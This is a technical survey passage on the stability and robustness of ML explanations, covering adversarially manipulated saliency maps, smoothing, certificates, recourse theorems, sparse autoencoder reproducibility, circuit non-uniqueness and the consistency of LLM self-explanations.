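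Even after random changes of that size, the heatmaps kept on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, whether they were made with the gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Two random sets of 1,000 out of 50,000 pixels would share 2%. The low overlap exaggerates the visible damage, because the random changes left the overall shape of the heatmaps largely intact. The deliberate changes had a much larger effect, and integrated gradients were the hardest to alter. Influence functions, which score training examples, were also vulnerable. In a test with 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after deliberate changes of the same size.

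Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new heatmap. Their search minimises

$$\lVert E(x')-t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x')-g(x)\rVert^2$$

where *t* is the target heatmap, *g* the network's full list of outputs and γ the weight on keeping those outputs constant. For each of six explainers, they altered 100 randomly chosen images, taking each target from the heatmap of another image. A picture of a dog, for example, got the heatmap of a cat. All classifications stayed the same, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. The method worked on the network VGG-16 and gave comparable results on three others. In one demonstration, the heatmap became a legible sentence stating that someone had manipulated it.

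Both searches used the network's internals, so they show what a well-informed attacker could do. The random changes better indicate what ordinary camera noise might do. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their results don't show that the explainers are broken. The gradient correctly measured the network's sensitivity at both images, as it did for the two applicants, so the large difference between the two gradients came from the network.

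### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect geometrically. All the inputs to which a network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. An attacker who wants to keep the output constant must move along this surface. The gradient's direction can then change only as fast as the perpendicular turns, and curvature measures how fast that is. If *n* is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

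$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

where *d* is the distance along the surface, λ_max the strongest curvature in the area and C a constant that depends on the network's weights. The bound holds for networks built with the softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, a rounded version of ReLU that becomes sharper as β grows.

For f = max(x₁, x₂), the inputs with an output of 1 form two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The two applicants are on either side of this corner, each 0.01 from it. The curvature at the corner is infinite, so the gradient, which is perpendicular to these lines, turns abruptly by 90 degrees. ReLU networks have many such corners. The theorem covers only the gradient, and the evidence for the other explainers is experimental.

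Ghorbani and colleagues add that images have a very large number of dimensions. In a model f = g(wᵀx), shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes each gradient score by a proportion of

$$\epsilon\,\lVert w\rVert_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If *w* has length 1 and all *d* weights are equal in size, that sum is √d, or about 390 for the 150,000 colour values of an ordinary test photograph. Many invisible shifts can therefore add up to a large effect. In this simple model, however, every score changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels survives. Reordering them takes a network that combines several such units.

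### Smoothing and its costs

The most common remedy is to average explanations over a neighbourhood, as SmoothGrad does. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that this bounds the Lipschitz ratio. The bound is proportional to the model's largest gradient, inversely proportional to the width of the noise, and independent of the number of features.

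In the table, SmoothGrad cuts the ratio from 100 to 5.6, but it also gives the first applicant's credit history a score of 0.47, although small changes in that figure have no effect on her output. Whether this is an error depends on the size of the changes she has in mind. Yeh and colleagues measure the mismatch with infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb E_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top E(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

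Here *I* is a random change to the input, the first term is the effect that the scores predict, and the bracketed difference is the actual effect. If *I* raises or lowers one of the first applicant's two figures by 0.005, the gradient predicts every effect exactly and SmoothGrad doesn't. If the change is 0.2 instead, the infidelity is 0.018 for the gradient and 0.009 for SmoothGrad, because a change that large often crosses the crease.

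Yeh and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad lowered the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The gains were smaller on photographs. For the gradient multiplied by the input, max-sensitivity on ImageNet fell from 1.16 to 0.59, but infidelity only fell from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, infidelity fell from 15.99 to 13.94 and max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. Yeh and colleagues also prove that smoothing reduces infidelity under certain conditions, chiefly that the explanation varies much more across the neighbourhood than the model does. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the conflict is between fidelity at one point and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood.

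Dombrowski and colleagues compute the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network, in which softplus with β around 1 replaces ReLU. This restored the original heatmaps of manipulated images, and attacks aimed at the smoothed explainer were much less successful. The method needs one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy inputs, typically needs 10 to 50. The two techniques are closely related, and for a network with a single unit they are equivalent if the noise has a suitable distribution.

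But the original model made the decision, not the softplus copy. In the bank's small model, with β = 1, an applicant with the figures 1 and 0 would get gradient scores of 0.73 and 0.27, although her second figure would have to change a lot before it affected the original model's output. A larger β would correct this but bring back more of the jump, so the user also has to choose β.

Training a network to be smoother avoids the mismatch, because the smoother network also makes the decisions. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest training methods that limit a network's non-linearity, and Yeh and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered both the sensitivity and the infidelity of gradient explanations. Such training doesn't help with a model already in use, and it can reduce accuracy, as it did for the adversarially trained classifiers that Bansal and colleagues tested.

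### Guarantees

The measures above depend on a search for the nearby input that changes the explanation most, and the search can miss it. A certificate is a proof that no input within a stated distance changes the explanation by more than a given amount. Researchers first developed certificates for predictions, using randomized smoothing. This method takes a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and the winning class provably stays the same for every input within a radius R.

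*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends this to heatmaps by treating them as segmentations, in which each pixel gets a label instead of a score. The certificate shows which pixels keep their label when the input changes by up to R. Earlier certificates only bounded the change in the whole heatmap, which is hard to interpret. The user loses the scores, and the guarantee covers the smoothed heatmap, not the original explainer's heatmap. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because software has to estimate the vote from a sample.

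In some recent guarantees, "stability" refers to a different property. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treats an explanation as a set of features that is enough to preserve the prediction when all other features are masked. The explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when some of the masked features are revealed. In the paper's example, the model still recognises a loggerhead turtle from the parts of a photograph that LIME selects, but revealing three more parts changes the prediction to "coral reef".

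Hard stability at radius *r* requires the prediction to survive every possible addition of up to *r* features. Checking them all is usually impossible, and earlier work obtained guarantees only by heavily smoothing the classifier, which costs accuracy. Jin and colleagues instead estimate the stability rate, the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. The number of random additions one must test is

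$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ. To be within 10 percentage points with 90% confidence takes 150 tests, regardless of the model or the number of features. If about 300 tests all leave the prediction unchanged, one can be 95% confident that at most 1% of additions would change it. That is weaker than true hard stability, since a rare harmful addition may remain, but it requires no change to the classifier.

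This kind of stability doesn't imply continuity. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debt or credit-history figure exceeds 0.9, and a masked figure counts as zero. For both applicants in the earlier example, debt alone and credit history alone are each perfectly stable explanations. An explainer could still give debt as the reason for one applicant and credit history for the other.

### Advice that has to jump

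Some uses of explanations can conflict with continuity, the requirement that small changes in the input produce only small changes in the explanation. For example, someone refused a loan wants recourse, meaning a change within their power that would get them the loan. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some models, no feature attribution method can both be continuous and always point to such a change.

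Their definition of recourse is lenient. Suppose the applicant can change her features by a total distance of at most δ. If some change within that limit would satisfy her, the scores must point in the direction of one such change, but any such direction is acceptable and the size of the scores doesn't matter. If no such change exists, the scores can be anything.

Suppose a bank offers loans for at most two years or at least four, and applicants can change the term they ask for by up to a year and a half. Someone who asks for 2.25 years can succeed only by shortening the term, so her score must be negative. Someone who asks for 3.75 years can succeed only by lengthening it, so her score must be positive. If the score were continuous, it would be zero somewhere between those two terms, by the intermediate value theorem. But everyone between them could also succeed by changing the term, and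 a score of zero gives no direction, so the score must jump from negative to positive.

Fokkema and colleagues sketch the same argument for f = x², where a user wants to raise the output by τ and δ² is greater than τ. Moving left works for x ≤ (δ² − τ)/(2δ), and moving right works for x ≥ −(δ² − τ)/(2δ), so the two regions overlap around zero. SmoothGrad's score is 2x, which is continuous but equals zero at x = 0, so it indicates no direction there even though either would work.

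The general theorem needs three assumptions. First, whether the user is satisfied depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change. Second, there is some output with which she is not already satisfied and another that would satisfy her. Third, the possible inputs include a line segment longer than δ along which she can move freely. The proof constructs a continuous model along that segment with the same conflict between left and right.

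A practical example came from van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. The researchers built a check that accepts a picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. SHAP gave them all a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive score. None of these scores showed that darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

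The theorem doesn't apply to every model. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, then each refused applicant has a single nearest accepted input, and the change needed to reach it varies continuously with the applicant's own input. If the bank accepts anyone whose larger risk figure is at most 0.5, the nearest accepted input for both of the earlier applicants is (0.5, 0.5). Their advice is then (−0.50, −0.49) and (−0.49, −0.50), which gives a ratio of 1. The gradient had a ratio of 100, and if the two applicants had followed it, each would have lowered only one figure and still been refused.

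If the bank instead accepts anyone whose smaller figure is at most 0.5, the region of accepted applicants is not convex. The smallest change that would get the first applicant accepted is to lower her credit-history figure by 0.49, and for the second it is to lower her debt figure by the same amount. The advice is correct for both, even though it differs sharply between two similar applicants.

Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse before continuity when the two conflict. This seems right, since advice that doesn't work is no help to an applicant, even if similar applicants get similar advice. They also suggest giving a set of options instead of one. If the bank told everyone who asks for about three years that either two or four would be acceptable, similar applicants would get almost the same letter. But an option would still disappear abruptly for applicants who could no longer reach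 it.

### Inputs that are equivalent but not close

Two inputs can be equivalent for a model without being close together. Rotating a photograph may change nearly every pixel, and listing the atoms of a molecule in a different order rearranges the whole input. Rewording a question to a language model is a looser case of the same kind. These changes leave the model as it is, unlike the recoding of inputs discussed earlier. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) considers models whose output is exactly the same after any transformation *g* in a symmetry group G, so that f(gx) = f(x).

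The right requirement depends on the type of explanation. Scores for training examples should be the same before and after the transformation, which is invariance: E(gx) = E(x). Scores for input features should move with the features, which is equivariance: E(gx) = gE(x). If an image shifts ten pixels to the right, its heatmap should shift with it. Crabbé and van der Schaar measure equivariance as

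$$\mathrm{Equiv}(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\mathrm{sim}\bigl[E(gx),\,gE(x)\bigr]$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of scores that point in the same direction. The invariance score replaces gE(x) with E(x).

The bank's model max(x₁, x₂) is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two figures never changes the output, and the two applicants have the same figures in swapped order. Equivariance therefore requires the gradient to change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which is the same jump that gave a Lipschitz ratio of 100. An explainer that returned (1, 0) for both applicants would be perfectly continuous between them, but its equivariance score would be only 0.5. The Shapley values of 0.505 and 0.495 do well on both continuity and equivariance.

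The gradient passes this test whenever the symmetry only rearranges the inputs. If P is the matrix that rearranges them and f(Px) = f(x), the chain rule gives Pᵀ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x). Since P only rearranges entries, PPᵀ is the identity, so ∇f(Px) = P∇f(x). Explainers that use a baseline also need the symmetry to leave that baseline unchanged. For shifts, a uniformly black image meets this condition, but a photograph does not, because the shifted input would be compared with an unshifted baseline.

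Crabbé and van der Schaar tested these conditions on heart recordings, molecules, three-dimensional shapes, film reviews and images. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients using random baselines, was not equivariant. Shifting one picture of a T-shirt changed the heatmap, although the predicted probability stayed exactly the same. Scores for training examples were always invariant if the explainer computed them from the model's loss, but scores based on a hidden layer were invariant only if that layer was invariant.

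If an explainer fails the invariance test, averaging its output over all the symmetries of an input makes it exactly invariant. The computation required grows with the number of symmetries, which exceeded 10³² for some of the models whose output doesn't depend on the order of the input's elements. The user can then only average over a random sample of the symmetries, which gives an approximate result.

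All of this assumes that the model respects the symmetry exactly, but many models do so only approximately. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked one image classifier during training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant under rotations and reflections while its gradient lost its equivariance. This can happen because nearly equal outputs do little to constrain the gradients. A heatmap that doesn't rotate with its image may therefore still show the network's gradient correctly, so users need to measure how closely the network respects the symmetry before attributing the mismatch to the explanation method.

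## Explanations of a network's internal parts

An engineer who wants to repair a network needs to know the steps it takes to compute its output, but explainers that satisfy implementation invariance don't reveal them. Researchers usually describe these steps with sparse autoencoders, which list the things a network represents, or with circuits, which are subsets of the network's components that together carry out some behaviour.

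### A dictionary for activations

For every word a language model reads, each layer computes a list of numbers, the activations. Single numbers in the list usually respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the list as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

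Here *h* is the list of activations, *z* holds the strength of each feature and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training brings ĥ as close to *h* as possible while keeping most of *z* at zero. In the common TopK design, σ keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each feature's column in W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. These features are patterns inside the network, not inputs such as income or debt. To interpret a feature, researchers look for what the texts that activate it have in common, for example adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes".

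The explainer here is the autoencoder, which is trained separately from the network it explains. Its seed fixes the random starting weights, and its settings include the dictionary size and *k*. The network stays the same, so if a new seed yields a different dictionary, the difference is run-to-run variance. Such variance can be averaged away in sampled attributions because each score belongs to a known input. Dictionary features have no such shared labels across runs, so feature 12 in one run has no special connection with feature 12 in another.

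### Matching features between runs

Researchers therefore have to pair the features before they can compare them. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise the result by the average similarity of the pairs:

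$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac1n\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\langle a_i,b_j\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

where A and B are dictionaries of *n* features each and M ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Others count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7, which is an angle of about 46 degrees. Unrelated directions almost never come that close. In 768 dimensions, a typical size for a small language model, the nearest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14 with a given feature.

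The share of features counted as matched still depends on the threshold. Suppose five pairs have cosines of 0.98, 0.95, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.20. Their average is 0.71, but the share of matched features is 80% at a threshold of 0.65, 60% at 0.7 and 40% at 0.9. A threshold is easiest to defend when few pairs lie near it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found two fairly distinct groups of pairs, one with high similarity and one with low.

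Features with similar directions also tend to have similar meanings. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each feature in a pair separately, then rate how alike the two descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

### How many features two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on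 the small model, about 35% of a run's features had no match in any of the other eight. Larger autoencoders and larger *k* reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

Many, but not all, of the unshared features were hard to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test of how well the description predicted the feature's activity. The feature paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10, so someone who had trained only the other autoencoder would probably not have found it.

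More recent studies report higher figures, mostly for smaller dictionaries. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, wanted a short list of the types of reasoning step that a model uses, so they gave their autoencoder only 15 features and trained it on activations averaged over whole sentences. Across five seeds, two runs shared 14 of the 15 features (93%). Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied text embeddings, which each represent a whole text as one list of numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing in another run.

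| Study | What the autoencoder explains | Features in the dictionary | Shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentences in a model's reasoning | 15 | 93% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 512 | 92% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 4,096 | 87% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | A layer of GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 32,768 | 55% |
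| Paulo and Belrose | A layer of Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | A layer of Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Peng and colleagues compare only the decoder directions and choose the pairing that puts as many pairs as possible above 0.7, so their rule is more generous than Paulo and Belrose's. That may account for some of the gap between 55% and 42% at the same dictionary size. Gerasimov and colleagues let several features share one partner, but got nearly the same result with a one-to-one rule. Peng and colleagues also raised *k* from 32 to 64 for their largest dictionary in the table, which may have lowered its figure. The downward trend with size is still likely to be real, because Paulo and Belrose also found it when they changed only the size.

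The number of shared features can grow even as their percentage falls. In Peng and colleagues' runs, the number rose from 470 to 3,564 and then to 17,856 as the dictionary grew. A larger dictionary gives the user more reproducible features, but also many more that another seed would not produce.

### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should report consistency between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction error. Interpreting thousands of features takes a lot of work, which has to be repeated if the next run produces different features. Methods that steer a model or remove knowledge from it by changing particular features also assume that those features are well defined. They agree that a single run is good enough for exploration, but argue that claims about causes or safety need a measured level of stability.

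They also show that fairly high consistency is possible. TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M reached an average similarity of 0.80. This is close to a best case, since the researchers had tuned each design's settings for the highest consistency. Similarity also varied widely between features, averaging 0.96 for the 33 most frequently active and 0.51 for the 127 rarest.

In theory, agreement could be perfect. Suppose every list of activations is a sum of at most *k* features, and different combinations of *k* features never produce the same list. A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt then says that a suitable set of

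$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples determines a dictionary of *n* features completely, apart from their order and scale. For 16 features with three active at once, that is just under a million examples. For 16,384 features with 32 active, it is about 10²⁰⁰. Far fewer can be enough in practice. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, 50,000 examples let TopK autoencoders recover the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. But the theorem gives no assurance about dictionaries of realistic size.

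Two runs can also produce dictionaries that are both nearly correct but differ from each other. When Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder room for 160 features on data that contained only 80, the learned features matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, but the features from two runs matched each other with a similarity of only 0.77. With spare capacity, several learned directions can represent the same true feature, and which directions are learned varies between runs.

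Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the directions can point. They first group the activations into 32,000 clusters, whose centres form a matrix C, and then require the dictionary to be

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each feature is a weighted average of cluster centres plus a small correction from Λ. This largely prevents the autoencoder from placing a feature in a direction far from any real activation, which an ordinary autoencoder can do. On the image model DINOv2, with 2,000 features, average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while the share of variance explained by the reconstruction barely changed (89.5% against 89.3%). An older technique, convex non-negative matrix factorization, was equally stable but explained only 55% of the variance.

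Their pseudocode starts each dictionary at the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres also share a starting dictionary. Part of the gain may therefore come from this shared starting point, as it would with a fixed seed. Fel and colleagues also made collages of four objects and checked whether the autoencoder had a single feature that detected each object. With the restriction, average accuracy on DINOv2 was 94%, compared with 81% for TopK, which suggests that the restriction makes the features more accurate as well as more repeatable.

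The studies disagree about which of the standard designs is most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK among the best. In the other three comparisons, it was less consistent than the older design, which uses ReLU units and a penalty on the total strength of the features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' runs with about 60 active features, 0.3% of the older design's features and 9.8% of TopK's were unstable, meaning that they reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. But the older design explained less of the variance, 83% against 89%. A third design, JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, had 3.4% unstable features and explained 88%.

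### Mistakes or alternative descriptions

If two autoencoders learn different dictionaries, at least one may be wrong, or the network's activations may have several equally good descriptions. Either could be true in a simple case where the activations lie in a plane. Suppose autoencoder A learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and autoencoder B learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two directions from either dictionary, so both autoencoders can reconstruct the activations perfectly. Yet each feature's best match in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no pair passes the threshold of 0.7.

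If the activations are spread evenly in all directions, neither dictionary is better. If they all lie at 0, 120 or 240 degrees, A needs one active feature to represent each activation and B needs two. In that case, A describes how the data are built, and B is only a less efficient encoding of them.

Peng and colleagues argue that there is one correct dictionary. They assume that every list of activations is a sum of at most K "atomic" features and that these features occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe the activations exactly with fewer active features, and that a smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many. They also prove that an autoencoder too small for all the atomic features recovers the most common ones first.

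If this view is right, features from small dictionaries should persist in larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both sets of texts. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their features, while at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, matched. On this view, unmatched features are often mixtures that a larger dictionary would separate. For example, one feature in a small dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and the largest dictionary had separate features for these.

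If several descriptions are valid instead, the unmatched features should not settle with any amount of training, but they should cover the same part of the activation space in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found some support for both predictions. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion words and word fragments, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The main directions covered by one run's unstable features were also close to those of other runs. This second finding is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the unstable features covered the equivalent of about 60% of all dimensions, and two regions that large overlap considerably by chance.

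In a clearer, synthetic experiment, they built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The data had a correct list of features, but the autoencoders could not find all of it because features crowded into a plane are combinations of one another. Peng and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that no small group of features comes close to cancelling out, as the three directions of A do when added together.

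Each view may therefore be right about part of a dictionary, with a single answer for common, well-separated features and several for crowded ones. It is still unclear how large each part is. About half of the features in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries of size 32,768 had no match in at least one of the two larger dictionaries.

Unstable features matter less to the model on average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. But some researchers hope to list every feature in a model so they can check, for example, that it will never lie. On either view, the absence of a feature for lying from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none. The feature may be too rare for a dictionary of that size, or that run may have spread it over several others.

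Automated scores for the descriptions don't solve the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit is a set of a network's components and the connections between them. The simplest test of a circuit removes the rest of the network and measures how often the circuit's output differs from the full network's. This rate is called the circuit error. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that correspond to its variables. The algorithm passes this test if changing a variable affects the algorithm's output in the same way that making the corresponding change to the neurons affects the network's output.

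Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough to check every circuit, and they found 85 with no errors. On average, a circuit's activations fitted 536 different assignments of logic gates to its units. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network, and both algorithms passed.

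The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had exactly one. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but not to one.

Some of this multiplicity is easy to produce. Adding a component that has no effect to a perfect circuit gives a second perfect circuit, and XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, on which circuits could disagree. However, Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

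Language models are far too large to search exhaustively, but researchers can still look for two circuits that both work. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" if two circuits each nearly preserve the model's performance on a task but have few connections in common. Both circuits can still be correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Llama-2 7B has several parallel pathways that write the same answer, and that models can run more than one algorithm for a task at once. This is similar to the case of the loan applicant with two disqualifying problems, each of which is enough for a refusal.

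An experiment could help tell these cases apart. If two circuits are parallel pathways, disabling either one should leave the behaviour largely intact, and disabling both should remove it. If they are competing accounts of the same neurons, they should make different predictions for some intervention or new input, and at most one can be right. If no possible test separates them, the choice between them is a matter of convenience. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results.

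They also discuss a pragmatic position, on which an explanation need only help people predict or control the network. This makes uniqueness less important for some purposes. An engineer who wants to strengthen a behaviour can work with any circuit that produces it, but one who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to find all such circuits, because any that remain could still produce it.

### Circuits under new data and settings

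Software for finding circuits usually gives each connection a score and keeps those with the highest. The score of a connection *e* is the change in the model's output when *e* alone carries the value it would have had for an altered prompt:

$$S(e)=Y\bigl(x,M_e(x_{\mathrm{alt}})\bigr)-Y\bigl(x,M_e(x)\bigr)$$

Here Y is a measure of the output, *x* is the original prompt and M_e is the value that the connection carries. The software averages the scores over many prompts. Computing the scores exactly is slow, so the software often estimates them from gradients. One version uses a form of integrated gradients.

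Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuits vary. For GPT-2, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean, and with gradient estimates it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which can still be enough to move connections close to the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

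The researchers repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the prompts, for three small language models and three tasks. The Jaccard index of two circuits' connections averaged 0.56, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index rose to about 0.8 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated new sets of them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index reaches 0.8 under resampling.

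Changing the settings had larger effects. On one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a sentence with a year later than the one mentioned. Two combinations of settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with only three in common. Their errors were almost equal, at 19% and 20%. On a task about identifying the right person in a sentence, two circuits of six and nine connections shared only one. Both of these circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so neither explained the behaviour, and this case is weak evidence of rival explanations.

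Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the lack of a unique answer in the XOR networks. More prompts or better score estimates could reduce instability, but they would not help if several circuits passed every test even with unlimited data.

Coarser circuits are more consistent but less specific to their tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of large components, such as whole attention heads, with circuits made of individual neurons, on six tasks and five models. The circuits of large components were highly consistent within a task. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as disabling another task's circuit, because the circuits mostly consisted of the same components. The neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks but much less consistent.

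## Explanations that language models write of their own answers

A user can ask a language model to explain its own answer, and the explanation is ordinary text instead of a list of scores. Some prompts make the model write its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, while others ask for a justification afterwards.

The four demands carry over with some changes. The seed fixes the random choice of each word. The settings are the wording of the prompt and the temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours the most probable next word. At a temperature of zero, it should always choose that word. Similar inputs are paraphrases of a question or closely related questions. The demand on equivalent models is less clear, because it depends on whether the explanation counts as part of the output. If it does, functionally equivalent models write the same explanations by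 definition. If only the answers count, a developer could fine-tune a model to cite debt in every refusal without changing any decision, and its explanations would then differ from those of the equivalent original.

Rerunning a model, changing its settings, or switching to an equivalent model or a similar input can change the answer as well as the explanation. *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a changed decision from a changed explanation of the same decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that asking for an explanation also affects how accurately models answer, so the model may be explaining an answer it would not otherwise have given.

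### Shared words and shared reasons

Suppose a bank asks a language model whether to lend to someone who earns 40,000 dollars a year, owes 20,000 and has had credit for one year. The model answers no in three runs but gives a different explanation each time. The last two columns show what each explanation implies about two related applicants.

| Run | Explanation | Same applicant without debt | Same applicant with ten years of credit |
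|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her debt is too high. Her short credit history does not matter. | Yes | No |
| 2 | Her credit history is too short. Her high debt does not matter. | No | Yes |
| 3 | She owes half a year's pay, more than anyone on that salary can safely repay, however long they have borrowed. | Yes | No |

Runs 1 and 2 use the same words in a different order, so their Jaccard index is 1, but they disagree about both related applicants. Runs 1 and 3 give the same reason but share no words, so their index is 0.

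Paraphrase can make a model look far less stable than it is. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to match clients with financial advisers and to name the three client features that had most influenced the choice. They then repeated each query and counted how many of the three positions had changed. The models changed 93% of positions when they could name features in their own words, but 24% when they had to pick from a fixed list of 18 names. Even 24% is considerable for a study that used a temperature of zero. If every change came from two features swapping places, about 35% of repeats would contain a swap.

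Many researchers compare sentence embeddings instead of words. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), responses to questions about bird flu had an average similarity above 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, under each of five styles of reasoning prompt. That shows the responses discussed much the same things, but they could still have differed on a decisive point.

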